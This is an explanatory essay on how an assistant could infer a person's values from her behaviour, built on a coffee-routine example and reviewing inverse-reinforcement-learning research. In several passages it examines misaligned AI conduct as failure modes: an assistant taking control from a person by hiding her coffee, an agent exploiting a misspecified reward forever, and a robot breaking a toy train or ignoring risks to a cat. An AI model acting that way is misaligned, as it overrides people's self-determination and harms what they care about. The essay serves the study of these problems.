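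In the last experiment, 50 people judged the three lunches with two visits to the doughnut shop, and 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority and give a margin of 7 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. For 50 people, though, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95 per cent margin is about 14. So the result doesn't establish that most people draw the same inference as the program, though it does show that many don't simply count visits.

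The walkers were also imaginary, so the tests could show only that the program and the participants explain behaviour in similar ways. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement. The program could detect temptation only because the researchers had specified what form temptation takes.

### Any reward fits some planner

An assistant with no such list of weaknesses is in a much worse position. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only her policy and has to infer both from it.

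Their theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is almost trivial, because whatever Ana does, we can define a planner that produces exactly that behaviour from any reward function. With that planner, her behaviour is compatible with her loving coffee, hating it or caring only about the colour of the kettle.

They then describe three extreme pairs of planner and reward, which they call degenerate. These pairs are easiest to see in Ana's kitchen if we ignore the two ordinary mornings when she skipped coffee and treat her policy as "on an ordinary morning, make coffee".

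| Planner | Reward | Ana on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always makes coffee | 0 for everything | She cares about nothing and just does this |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for making coffee, 0 for skipping it | She values doing exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for making coffee, 0 for skipping it | She hates making coffee and always picks the worst option |

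The last Ana would be grateful if someone took the kettle away, and she would make coffee every ordinary morning until then.

Her noisy choices also fit a model in which her values are reversed. In the noisy-rational model, the log-odds that she makes coffee are 0.26 × (20 − *c*), where *c* is the effort in minutes. In the reversed model, a cup is worth −20 minutes to her, she enjoys every minute of effort, and *b* is −0.26 instead of 0.26, so she tends to choose whatever is worse for her. The two minus signs cancel, so both models give the same probability of making coffee on each of the 72 mornings, and also for a coffee that takes 35 minutes or any other amount of effort.

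This problem differs from the ambiguity that remains when Ana chooses well. With that ambiguity, a trip to a café could show whether she valued the coffee itself or the making of it. But in this case, whatever she does about the café, the upside-down Ana does the same for the opposite reason. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that watching someone in more environments does not necessarily help. They also use an earlier result to show how badly an assistant could do without knowing the person's values. For any plan it might follow, some reward function that the person's behaviour cannot rule out makes the plan at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

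### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

In the more surprising part of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't dismiss the upside-down Ana as needlessly complicated, even though scientists routinely reject contrived theories in favour of simple ones.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit Ana must together generate her policy, so they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs come very close to that minimum. A program for "she cares about nothing and just does this" needs only the policy and a line or two more. The pair in which she always picks the worst option needs only a few extra symbols.

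A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is, which makes the explanation longer. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include such details. They can't all be deduced from her policy (what she would do in each situation), because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. When Slovic and Tversky asked people which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, the answers varied, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

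So an assistant that looked for the shortest explanation would tend to settle on a degenerate one. Even if it found the sensible explanation, it couldn't use simplicity to rule out the version that reverses both the planner and the reward, because that version takes hardly any extra code.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about mirror images and degenerate pairs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture, for mostly qualitative reasons, that the sensible explanation is longer. But the mirror image is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity, since an assistant that maximised its reward function would do the opposite of everything Ana wants.

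The theorem is not evidence that Ana hates coffee. Shah, in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, compares the need for some assumption about planners to the problem of induction. No observation can exclude an invisible god who will turn off the sun tomorrow, but people plan for tomorrow anyway. The theorem matters more for explanations that people take seriously. A woman who drinks coffee daily may love it, or she may be struggling to give it up. Both explanations are reasonable, so the assistant can't choose between them by ruling out absurdities.

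### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the assistant needs normative assumptions that no amount of observation can supply. These are assumptions about what people value or what counts as reasonable behaviour, such as "People don't systematically aim for what is worst for them." That assumption rules out the upside-down Ana, but both the Ana who loves coffee and the one who wants to give it up remain possible.

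A stronger assumption sets a limit on how badly she chooses. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study a learner that watches several imperfect people and knows an upper limit on how much each of them loses by not behaving optimally. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every person's loss stays within their limit. They prove that under certain conditions this method recovers the right set of rewards even if nobody in the data behaves well, whereas standard methods based on noisy rationality or on ranking the demonstrators can remain wrong by a fixed amount.

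Ana's two kinds of morning can stand in for two people with the same tastes. Suppose the assistant assumes that she loses at most 5 minutes per morning on average through her choices. A cup can't be worth nothing to her, because she would then lose 7 minutes on nearly every ordinary morning, which exceeds the limit. With the grinder broken, she makes coffee half the time, so half the difference between the cup's worth and 20 minutes can't exceed 5. Together these put the cup's worth between 10 and 30 minutes. If the limit is 17 minutes instead, the range runs from about −11 to 54 and again includes the woman who wants to give up coffee. The record is the same in both cases, so the change in range comes entirely from the limit, which the assistant had to get from somewhere else. Kim and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the actual average loss is within that limit.

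Another possibility is to look at how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet, perhaps because she wants his money and thinks her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, the code would show whether she was calculating the odds from her cards or from Bob's behaviour. Since she is human, someone would have to work out what her brain activity represents, which requires assumptions of its own.

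### Learning the biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to learn the planner from data. It begins with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. A noisy-rational model can't capture his underestimate of the work. A model built on the wrong bias, such as impatience for immediate pleasure, can do worse. A machine using it may infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and might try to help by deleting his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

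Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, using simulated people who moved around a grid. Some were impatient, and others were overconfident, too cautious or short-sighted. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers had to make some assumptions, and they tried two. In one version, the network learned the biases from tasks in which the simulated person's reward was known, then inferred the rewards in new tasks. In the other, the network started as a nearly perfect planner and changed only as much as was needed to fit the behaviour.

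The results were mixed. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network is a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. When the network had to learn the planner and reward together with neither assumption, it did poorly, as the theorem would suggest. Shah told Filan that a machine acting on the inferred rewards earned roughly zero on average, about as much as if it had pursued a reward chosen at random.

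He also said that he had come to agree, for the most part, with using the noisy-rational model, because it gives every action some probability and gives better actions a higher one. He acknowledged that its main fault is treating any mistake a person makes regularly as something she wants. If Ana drinks coffee against her own judgement on 58 mornings out of 60, an assistant using the model will conclude that she wants it.

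Researchers are still exploring the use of tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that inferring rewards can be very sensitive to a wrong model of behaviour, and proposes training a system on such tasks to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Ana's assistant might use her commute, where it can safely assume that she wants to catch her train. If she often misses it by two minutes, she probably underestimates how long things take. But this helps the assistant interpret her coffee habits only if she has the same biases in both. Shah and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

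### How much a wrong model matters

Some errors about the planner are minor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the learner is wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are, it infers the right rewards multiplied by a constant. If the assistant assumes half of Ana's true *b*, it doubles both the worth of a cup and the cost of a minute, so the cup is still worth 20 minutes. The mistake does harm when the assistant fixes the cost of a minute at 1 and has seen only ordinary mornings, because its estimate then depends on *b*.

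A systematic bias, by contrast, can change the sign of the answer. If Ana wants to give up coffee, the assistant infers a value of 20 minutes when the commitment value is −10.

Some recent work therefore tries to model particular weaknesses. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory and infers the state of a person's memory from what she does. If Ana made a second cup because she had forgotten the first, an assistant using this method would not have to conclude that she wanted two. The method assumes that both the person and the observer know how the world works, and its model of memory is, according to the paper, probably too simple for real people.

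Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers, has a related problem. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that the method assumes people judge rationally and in line with their long-term aims. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the assumed rationality, the counterpart of Ana's *b*, from one response to the next, arguing that a system that trusts everybody less in situations that tend to mislead people also throws away the judgements of those who weren't misled. An assistant could similarly give more weight to Ana's choice of tea on a morning when the kitchen smelled of coffee than to her choice of coffee. But it would first have to believe that coffee was the temptation and tea the better judgement, which is what it is trying to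 find out.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can detect a bias. They model a person who tries several options repeatedly and learns which is best. Suppose Ana is trying different beans, and half the cups from one bag are good. She recognises every good cup but mistakes 40 per cent of the bad ones for good, so 70 per cent of the cups seem good to her. Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose cups from that bag really are good 70 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that for a fixed bias of this kind, nobody who sees only the choices can tell the two people apart better than chance, however long they watch.

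Confirmation bias is different because it grows with confidence. The surer Ana is that a bag is good, the more readily she overlooks a bad cup, and with some probability she will stay with an inferior bag for ever. Whether an observer could detect this by watching alone is still an open question. An observer who can interfere, such as an assistant, could find out by deliberately spoiling a run of her cups from that bag. Ana will give the bag up if she is unbiased, but she will carry on if her bias and confidence are strong enough. Biechy and colleagues show how to calculate a sufficient length for the run.

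### How people manage it

People judge each other's wants and weaknesses, though they can't observe anyone's planner any more than the assistant can. A friend who saw Ana sigh, look at the clock and put the kettle on might guess at once that she was trying to cut down. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people too. Since people often agree in these judgements, they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone.

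An assistant could try to learn those assumptions from how people interpret behaviour, and the agreement between Evans and colleagues' program and their participants is mildly encouraging. But it would also learn people's errors, including the tendency Mazar and Wood found to overrate the role of inner states such as tiredness. The friend also has an advantage because she has probably heard Ana complain about her sleep.

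Even if the assistant correctly concluded that Ana's coffee was a mistake by her own standards, it would still have to decide what to do about it. It could raise her score by hiding the tin. Armstrong and Mindermann see this danger in their own framework. They write that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible "would take control away" from her, and that the framework cannot yet represent self-determination. Ana may want to give up coffee and also want to do it herself, but a reward function that covers only drinks and minutes leaves out the second wish.

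## Values behind the routine

Ana may want her coffee mainly for what it leads to. It might keep her alert at work, warm her in a cold kitchen or give her a quiet quarter of an hour before the day begins. It might also give her time at the table with her partner, who drinks the second cup. These are indirect values, because the routine serves them but visibly produces only coffee.

Something has intrinsic value for Ana if she wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if she wants it as a means to something else. Coffee can have both, since she may enjoy the taste and need the caffeine. The assistant's estimate of 20 minutes combines both kinds of value.

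### Why people say they drink it

*Why Do You Drink Caffeine?* (Ágoston, Urbán and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire about people's motives for consuming caffeine. The researchers interviewed 26 regular caffeine consumers, collected 98 statements and cut them down to 39 possible reasons. They then gave the list to 400 Hungarian university students and 198 employees of a manufacturing company, who rated how often each reason applied to them, from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost always). The final version has 23 reasons, grouped into six motives.

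| Motive | Example of a reason | Everyone | Mainly coffee | Mainly tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | I like its taste | 3.47 | 3.68 | 3.50 |
| Habit | It is an enjoyable habit | 2.67 | 3.19 | 2.41 |
| Alertness | It helps when I am tired | 2.60 | 2.76 | 2.22 |
| Social | It goes well with a good conversation | 1.93 | 2.14 | 1.71 |
| Mood | It improves my mood | 1.81 | 1.98 | 1.51 |
| Symptom management | It reduces headaches | 1.67 | 1.96 | 1.40 |

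Coffee drinkers scored higher than tea drinkers on every motive except taste, where the difference was not significant. People aged 18 to 24 scored higher on alertness than older people, who scored higher on habit and symptom management. Women scored higher than men on four of the six motives, but they also consumed more caffeine.

The scores measure how often a reason applies, not how much it matters. Ana might drink coffee for the taste every day and for alertness only before difficult meetings, yet give up far more time for the alertness. The habit motive also differs from what psychologists mean by habit. Its two items describe coffee as a ritual and as an enjoyable habit, so a high score may mean that someone likes the routine rather than that she starts it without thinking.

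The final questionnaire also leaves out some reasons that people gave in the interviews, including the pleasure of a hot drink in cold weather and the atmosphere that goes with it. Ágoston and colleagues dropped these two because neither belonged clearly to a single motive. That makes sense for a general questionnaire, but Ana's main reason could be one of those it omits.

Evidence for the six motives in other countries is mixed. Küçükkasap and Uslu (2024), in *Motives for Caffeine Consumption Questionnaire (MCCQ)*, tested a Turkish version on 200 students and reproduced the six motives well. In Japan, Kato, Oshima and Watanabe (2026), in *Testing a beverage-context explanation for caffeinated beverage consumption motives in Japan*, surveyed 1,530 people about caffeinated drinks in general, then asked 1,190 of them about one drink each. The six-motive model fitted the first survey poorly,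 and its fit did not consistently improve in the second. The researchers, who were funded by a drinks company, also couldn't establish that the questions worked the same way for different drinks. Some of the gap between coffee and tea drinkers in Hungary may therefore come from how they understood the questions.

The broad list of motives is better supported than the exact division into six. *Consumers' Perceptions of Coffee Health Benefits and Motives for Coffee Consumption* (Samoggia and Riedel, 2019) cites a 54-paper review that found similar motives, with pleasure and practical effects the two most important across cultures.

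### What a single number leaves out

Researchers often represent a person's values with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the person values more. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that such a function records how much someone values an outcome but not why. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. An observer using IRL might conclude instead that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A utility function can give high numbers both to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it can't show that she values the first because of the second.

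He proposes calculating the value of an outcome *o* as its intrinsic worth, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

For an outcome *x* that either happens or doesn't, the impact simplifies to

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*) − *V*(not *x*)] × [*P*(*x* if *o*) − *P*(*x* if not *o*)]

The first bracket is how much better things are for the person if *x* happens. The second is how much *o* raises the chance of *x*, according to her own beliefs. Vaccination is therefore worth a lot to someone who catches flu easily and nothing to someone who is already immune, unless she values it for its own sake.

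On reading A, Ana values only the cup, not the making of it. Suppose the taste is worth 8 minutes to her, and being alert that morning is worth 40. She thinks she has a 0.8 chance of being alert with coffee and 0.5 without. A cup is then worth 8 + 40 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 20 minutes, which matches the assistant's estimate and so fits all 72 mornings.

Suppose Ana starts sleeping better, and her chance of being alert without coffee rises to 0.8. Coffee no longer makes a difference to her alertness, so a cup is worth only 8 minutes to her, for its taste. With *b* still at 0.26, the noisy-rational model predicts that she makes coffee on 56 per cent of ordinary mornings, down from 97. An assistant that had learned only "coffee is worth 20" would go on expecting 97 per cent. It would treat the first skipped cups as noise, and even after lowering its estimate, it couldn't identify what had changed.

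Changes elsewhere in Ana's life would also alter the worth of a cup.

| Situation | Worth of a cup, in minutes | Coffee on an ordinary morning | Coffee with a broken grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 8 + 40 × 0.3 = 20 | 97% | 50% |
| She sleeps better | 8 + 40 × 0 = 8 | 56% | 4% |
| Day off, being alert worth 10 | 8 + 10 × 0.3 = 11 | 74% | 9% |
| Job interview, being alert worth 80 | 8 + 80 × 0.3 = 32 | Over 99% | 96% |

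The difference could affect whether the assistant should suggest a repair. Suppose getting the grinder fixed would take four hours of Ana's time. If a cup is worth 20 minutes to her, a working grinder gains her 13 minutes a morning, which makes up for the four hours in 19 mornings. If she sleeps well and a cup is worth 8 minutes, the gain is 1 minute a morning, and it takes 240 mornings.

Dates would help the assistant test this explanation. If the 60 ordinary mornings were consecutive, about 17 fell at weekends. If Ana treated weekends like the day off in the table, she would have skipped coffee on four or five of those mornings, but she skipped it on only two mornings altogether. This is slight evidence that work isn't what makes alertness matter to her, though she could also be making coffee at weekends out of habit.

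Ana may value being alert at 40 minutes partly because it helps her work. She might value alertness itself at 10 minutes and a good morning's work at 100. If being alert raises her chance of a good morning's work from 0.6 to 0.9, that adds the other 30 minutes. The assistant must then avoid adding the work to the value of coffee separately, because the 40 minutes already include it.

It must also separate what coffee causes from what accompanies it. If Ana makes coffee more often after bad nights, she might be less alert on average on the mornings when she drinks it, even if every cup makes her more alert. De Font-Reaulx therefore bases the probabilities on what would happen if someone intervened to bring about the outcome, so that making coffee can't count as a sign that she slept badly.

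The value of one cup can also differ greatly from the value of drinking coffee every day. Ágoston and colleagues note that regular drinkers develop a tolerance to caffeine's alerting effect and may then drink coffee partly to relieve withdrawal. Ana's chance of being alert without coffee may be only 0.5 because she had coffee the day before. Suppose it would rise to 0.8 after a few weeks without any. Skipping a single ordinary cup would still leave her 13 minutes worse off, but once she had adjusted, giving up coffee altogether would leave her only 1 minute worse off each morning. The assistant needs the 13-minute figure to decide about tomorrow's cup and the 1-minute figure to advise her on quitting.

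Ana may not know any of this, and the formula uses her beliefs whether or not they are true. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it barely affects his health. He leaves open whether a machine should help such a person get what he wants or what he would want if his beliefs were true.

### Treating a means as an end

An assistant that mistakes a means for an end can make a worse mistake than missing a change, because it can work towards the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she would rather have had the ice cream but chose vegetables for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Similarly, Ana's assistant should look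 for better beans if she cares about the taste of her coffee, but it might help her more by keeping the house quiet at night if she needs to be alert.

The mistake is easy to make because people choose with the future in mind. A common way of learning rewards from choices assumes that people compare only the rewards they collect during the behaviour shown. If they also consider what each option leads to, the method counts those later benefits as rewards for the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps this way and the method has unlimited data, the reward it learns for each situation equals that situation's total value, apart from a constant.

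They use a small example to show how much damage this can do. An agent waits in an ordinary state until it gets a chance to move to an intermediate step, which has a reward of -1. From there it can go on to the goal, which has a reward of 1,000, and then it has to wait again. If the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1 in 100 at each moment, pursuing the goal earns an average of about 9.8 per moment. But suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives the intermediate step a reward of 50, a twentieth of the goal's. Under that function, staying at the intermediate step earns 50 per moment and pursuing the goal earns about 10. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the intermediate step forever and gets a true reward of -1 at every moment, which is the worst possible result.

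This can happen when the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat or prolong the means at any time. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the small example, though they point to similar behaviour in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. There, an agent trained on learned rewards climbed a ladder on the way to a key it needed and stayed at the top.

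Ana's kitchen meets both conditions to some extent. She needs to be alert for only one morning's work a day, but the assistant can serve any number of cups. If it values every cup at 20 minutes, it has a reason to keep serving them. Under de Font-Reaulx's formula, a second cup that makes her no more alert is worth at most 8 minutes, for its taste, and a cup late in the evening may have negative value if it keeps her awake.

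### The value of doing it herself

On reading B, Ana values making the coffee at 12 minutes and the cup at only 8. Economists use the term procedural utility for the value people place on how a result comes about, apart from the result itself.

Some experiments suggest that people enjoy food and drink more after a small ritual. In *Rituals Enhance Consumption* (2013), Vohs, Wang and colleagues report one in which 40 students either made a glass of lemonade or watched the experimenter make it. The steps were the same: pour in half the powder, half fill the glass with water, stir, wait 30 seconds and repeat with the rest. Students who made the lemonade rated its flavour 4.55 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.75 for those who watched.

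This is close to the choice between Ana making her coffee and the assistant making it, but the evidence is weak. The group was small and the difference was only just significant. The students also poured their own water, so some may have made stronger lemonade than the experimenter did, and the flavour score depended partly on sweetness.

In another experiment, 105 students ate carrots after making a series of gestures such as knocking on the desk and closing their eyes. Those who repeated the same gestures before each carrot rated their enjoyment at 4.80, compared with 3.69 for those whose gestures kept changing. Among those who repeated them, a wait before the last carrot raised enjoyment from 4.35 to 5.20. Waiting for her coffee to brew might therefore add to Ana's pleasure, although the model counts that time only as effort.

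A third experiment, with 52 students, found that they enjoyed chocolate more, and would pay more for it, if they broke and unwrapped it in a set way. Harvard has since found that one of the paper's four authors committed misconduct in other research, which she denies. Two of her co-authors say she helped collect data for the chocolate experiment but not for the lemonade and carrot experiments. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of any of these experiments.

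Rituals may also offer more than better taste. *How Positive and Negative Emotions Promote Ritualistic Consumption Through Different Mechanisms* reports an experiment in which 160 people rated either a ritualised or an ordinary way of consuming something. Those with the ritual found the procedure much more interesting and felt slightly more in control. But the rituals in the paper's experiments were new to the participants, whereas Ana made coffee on 64 of the 72 mornings, and any interest the ritual added for her may have worn off long ago.

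Research on self-made goods has a better record. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) had people assemble IKEA boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets. People valued things more if they had made them, and rated their own amateur work about as highly as experts' work. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the finding and attributes the effect to a feeling of ownership.

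The effect doesn't extend to everything people make. In *MyPortfolio*, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022) tested it with financial portfolios in a preregistered experiment. People who built their own portfolio felt more attached to it, but they didn't value it more or trade it differently. Ana could likewise be fond of making her own coffee but be unwilling to give up even one extra minute to do it. Her fondness would then add nothing to the 20 minutes under the definition of importance used here.

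There are also two reasons a home-made cup could be worth 12 minutes more to her than a served one. She may enjoy making it, as on reading B, or she may enjoy drinking it more because she made it. If she knocks the cup over before the first sip, how much she loses depends on which reason is right. If she enjoyed the making, she has already had 12 minutes' worth of pleasure and loses only the drink, worth 8 minutes. If her work only made the coffee better to drink, she loses all 20 minutes' worth.

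### Coffee for someone else

Suppose Ana always makes two cups and her partner drinks the second. The questionnaire of caffeine motives would not capture this, because it covers people's reasons for consuming caffeine themselves, and its social items are about company and conversation. Her own cup might be worth 9 minutes to her and his having coffee worth 11, if he never makes his own. The total is 20, so the record is the same as if her own cup were worth all 20. If he went away for a week, a pot would be worth only 9 minutes to her, and she would make coffee on about 63 per cent of ordinary mornings.

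In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. A person has sympathy when someone else's welfare affects her own. Ana feels better when her partner enjoys his coffee, and worse when he goes without. A person acts from commitment when her reason for acting doesn't depend on her own welfare, and she may knowingly choose what leaves her worse off. Ana might make the coffee because she promised to, even on mornings when she would be happier in bed.

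Sympathy fits easily into de Font-Reaulx's formula, with "he has his coffee" as one of the outcomes that Ana's routine affects. If the assistant made his cup instead, she would be just as pleased and would be spared the effort. If she acts from commitment, whether the assistant can take over depends on what she feels bound to do. It can keep a promise that he would have coffee, but not a promise that she would make it herself, perhaps because he cooks every evening.

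The formula can also represent this by giving "I kept my promise" a value of its own. That number would predict her choices, but it would no longer measure how much better off the coffee makes her. An assistant would be wrong to use it as a measure of her welfare, or to try to improve her welfare by persuading her to stay in bed.

Commitment and temptation can look alike because both can lead a person to make a choice that leaves her worse off. A woman who is trying to give up coffee may make a cup and regret it, while another may make a cup to keep a promise and stand by her choice. If the assistant treats every gap between choice and welfare as a mistake, it will try to correct both choices.

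Ana skipped coffee on 6 of the 12 mornings when the grinder was broken, so she can't have been keeping an unconditional promise to make it every day. She could still have promised to make it on the days when her partner leaves early, but the record doesn't show which days those were.

### Whether any reason could be made to fit

An assistant could invent a chain of reasons for anything Ana does. For example, it might suppose that she makes coffee to use up the beans, so that she can go to the shop, where she likes talking to the owner. The formula makes this easy, because countless combinations of tastes, probabilities and further aims add up to 20.

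De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's observation that chains of reasons must end somewhere. A man exercises to stay healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. The assistant can infer from this that Ana must want something for its own sake, but not what that is, and even an invented chain of reasons can end in a reasonable aim.

A better defence is that the assistant can check the consequences of a chain of reasons. If Ana made coffee only to annoy the neighbours with the grinder's noise, she would have had no reason to make six cups while the grinder was broken. If she makes it to get to the shop, she should lose interest when the owner goes on holiday. If alertness accounts for 12 of the 20 minutes, she should make coffee less often when she sleeps better, but if she cares only about the taste, better sleep should make no difference.

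Some of these observations would be quite informative. Suppose the assistant knows that Ana has started sleeping well, and it is comparing alertness with taste alone. If she skips coffee on an ordinary morning, the odds shift towards alertness by a factor of about 13. If she makes coffee on a morning when the grinder is broken, the odds shift towards taste by a factor of about 12. A cup on an ordinary morning would favour taste by a factor of only 1.7, because she would often make one whichever she valued.

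The assistant could always explain away a failed prediction by adding another reason. If Ana sleeps well and still makes as much coffee as ever, perhaps she now wants it for the warmth. The assistant should give this new reason little weight until it leads to a correct prediction, such as fewer cups in summer. The same standard should apply to the reasons people give for their own behaviour, since the students in Mazar and Wood's study overrated tiredness as a cause of their coffee drinking.

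These tests also assume that Ana tends to do what serves her aims, which behaviour alone can't establish, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. If she hated being alert but consistently acted against her aims, she would also make less coffee once she slept well, so we couldn't use the change in her sleep to tell whether she likes or hates being alert.

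## Values the routine never shows

Taste, alertness and habit all affect how often Ana makes coffee, even if the assistant can't separate them. Much of what she cares about has no effect on how often she makes it. Suppose she has a cat, and a small child who is asleep down the hall while she makes coffee. She would give up far more than 20 minutes to keep boiling water off the cat, but she hasn't had to on any of the 72 mornings.

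A value can affect Ana's choice only if her options differ in what they do to it. Let *w* be what her child's sleep is worth to her that morning, in minutes, and let *q* be how much making coffee raises the chance that the child wakes. The noisy-rational model becomes

ln(chance of making coffee ÷ chance of skipping it) = *b*(*v* − *c* − *qw*)

If the noise doesn't reach the child's room, *q* is 0 and *w* drops out. Ana would then make coffee just as often whether her child's sleep were worth 5 minutes to her or 500.

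The routine doesn't show how much Ana values the child and the cat, because nothing in it has threatened them. Other values would show only in rare events, such as a fire or a visit from a guest with a nut allergy. If something happens on one morning in a thousand, there is only a 7 per cent chance that 72 mornings will include it. Ana may also never have had the option that would show what she wants. She might like some privacy from the assistant, but the assistant has never seen her choose whether to have the camera on, and couldn't have, because a morning with the camera off would not be in the record.

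### A scorpion in the bedroom

De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the problem of predicting values a person has never shown from the ones she has. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. He defines a person's values to include how she would judge things she has never thought about, so she has a very large number of them.

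Suppose the assistant overcame every difficulty described so far and knew exactly how much Ana cares about everything her behaviour has involved, including the cup, making it and her partner's coffee. It still would not know how much she cares about scorpions, because countless complete sets of values fit that knowledge but differ on scorpions. If people valued everything in proportion to the pleasure it brings, the assistant could work out the rest. But de Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which have no obvious common measure.

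The more an assistant can affect, the more of these values it needs to know. De Font-Reaulx points out that a program that picks the next song on a playlist has to predict only tastes in music, while an AI more capable than people would have to predict correctly what people think of far-fetched catastrophes. Ana's assistant is somewhere in between. If it can only switch on the kettle, it can hardly affect the cat. Once it can carry boiling water, open windows and answer the door, it needs to know how Ana feels about scalds, draughts and strangers. It also needs to know how she feels about combinations. She may be happy with an open window and with a cat in the kitchen, but not with both on the fourth floor. Ten things that the assistant can either change or leave alone give 1,024 combinations.

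An assistant that has no figure for the cat in effect values it at 0, so it will accept any risk to the cat that saves Ana a few seconds.

### Reading the state of the kitchen

People forget to mention preferences that are already satisfied. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that earns a reward for every dish it serves. In its hurry it might knock over the wine or track oil across the furniture, because nobody thought to forbid it. But the state of the room is evidence of what people want. The floor is clean, and if nobody minded dirty floors, someone would have walked across it in dirty shoes by now.

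Suppose a glass jug stands beside Ana's kettle, and each morning a careless person would have a 5 per cent chance of breaking it and a careful one a 0.1 per cent chance. After 72 mornings, the chance that the jug is still whole is 93 per cent if she is careful and 2.5 per cent if she is careless. An intact jug therefore shifts the odds towards her being careful by a factor of about 37. If the jug were on a high shelf that nobody touches, it would survive either way, and the assistant would learn nothing from it about how careful she is.

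Even Ana's care around the jug by the kettle is poor evidence of how much the jug matters to her. If being careful takes her five seconds a morning and she chooses well, the jug must be worth at least 1.7 minutes of her time, but it could be worth a thousand times that.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned the idea into an algorithm. A robot sees a single state of the world, *s*₀, and assumes that a noisy-rational person called Alice has been acting there for some time. For any reward function θ, the probability of that state is

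*P*(*s*₀ given θ) = Σ *P*(past given θ)

where the sum covers every past that ends in *s*₀. The robot looks for the θ that makes this probability highest, then adds the result to the reward its designers specified.

The researchers tested this in small grid worlds against three other robots. One only followed its instructions, one was penalised for any change to the room, and one was penalised for making possible future states unreachable.

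| What the robot should do | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, unasked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Put a new battery in the train, unasked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
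| Avoid a vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for change immediately broke the toy train to stop it from moving. Shah and Krasheninnikov mention a milder failure of the same kind, in which a robot sent for coffee buys a cup because making one would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker.

The robot that simulated the past did better because it inferred what Alice must have done. Someone had to put the two apples in the basket, so she probably wanted apples. But the robot also drew some odd conclusions. When one battery was missing and the train was running, it inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. Ana's assistant, finding a warm cup and fewer beans in the tin, might similarly conclude that she wanted to get rid of the beans. The result also depended on how long the robot thought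 Alice had been there, since collecting only two apples in 100 steps would suggest that she hardly cared about apples.

The distant vase raises the same problem as the high shelf. Alice's shortest route never went near the vase, so the robot could not learn from finding it intact whether she cared about it, and walked straight through it. When the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and went around it.

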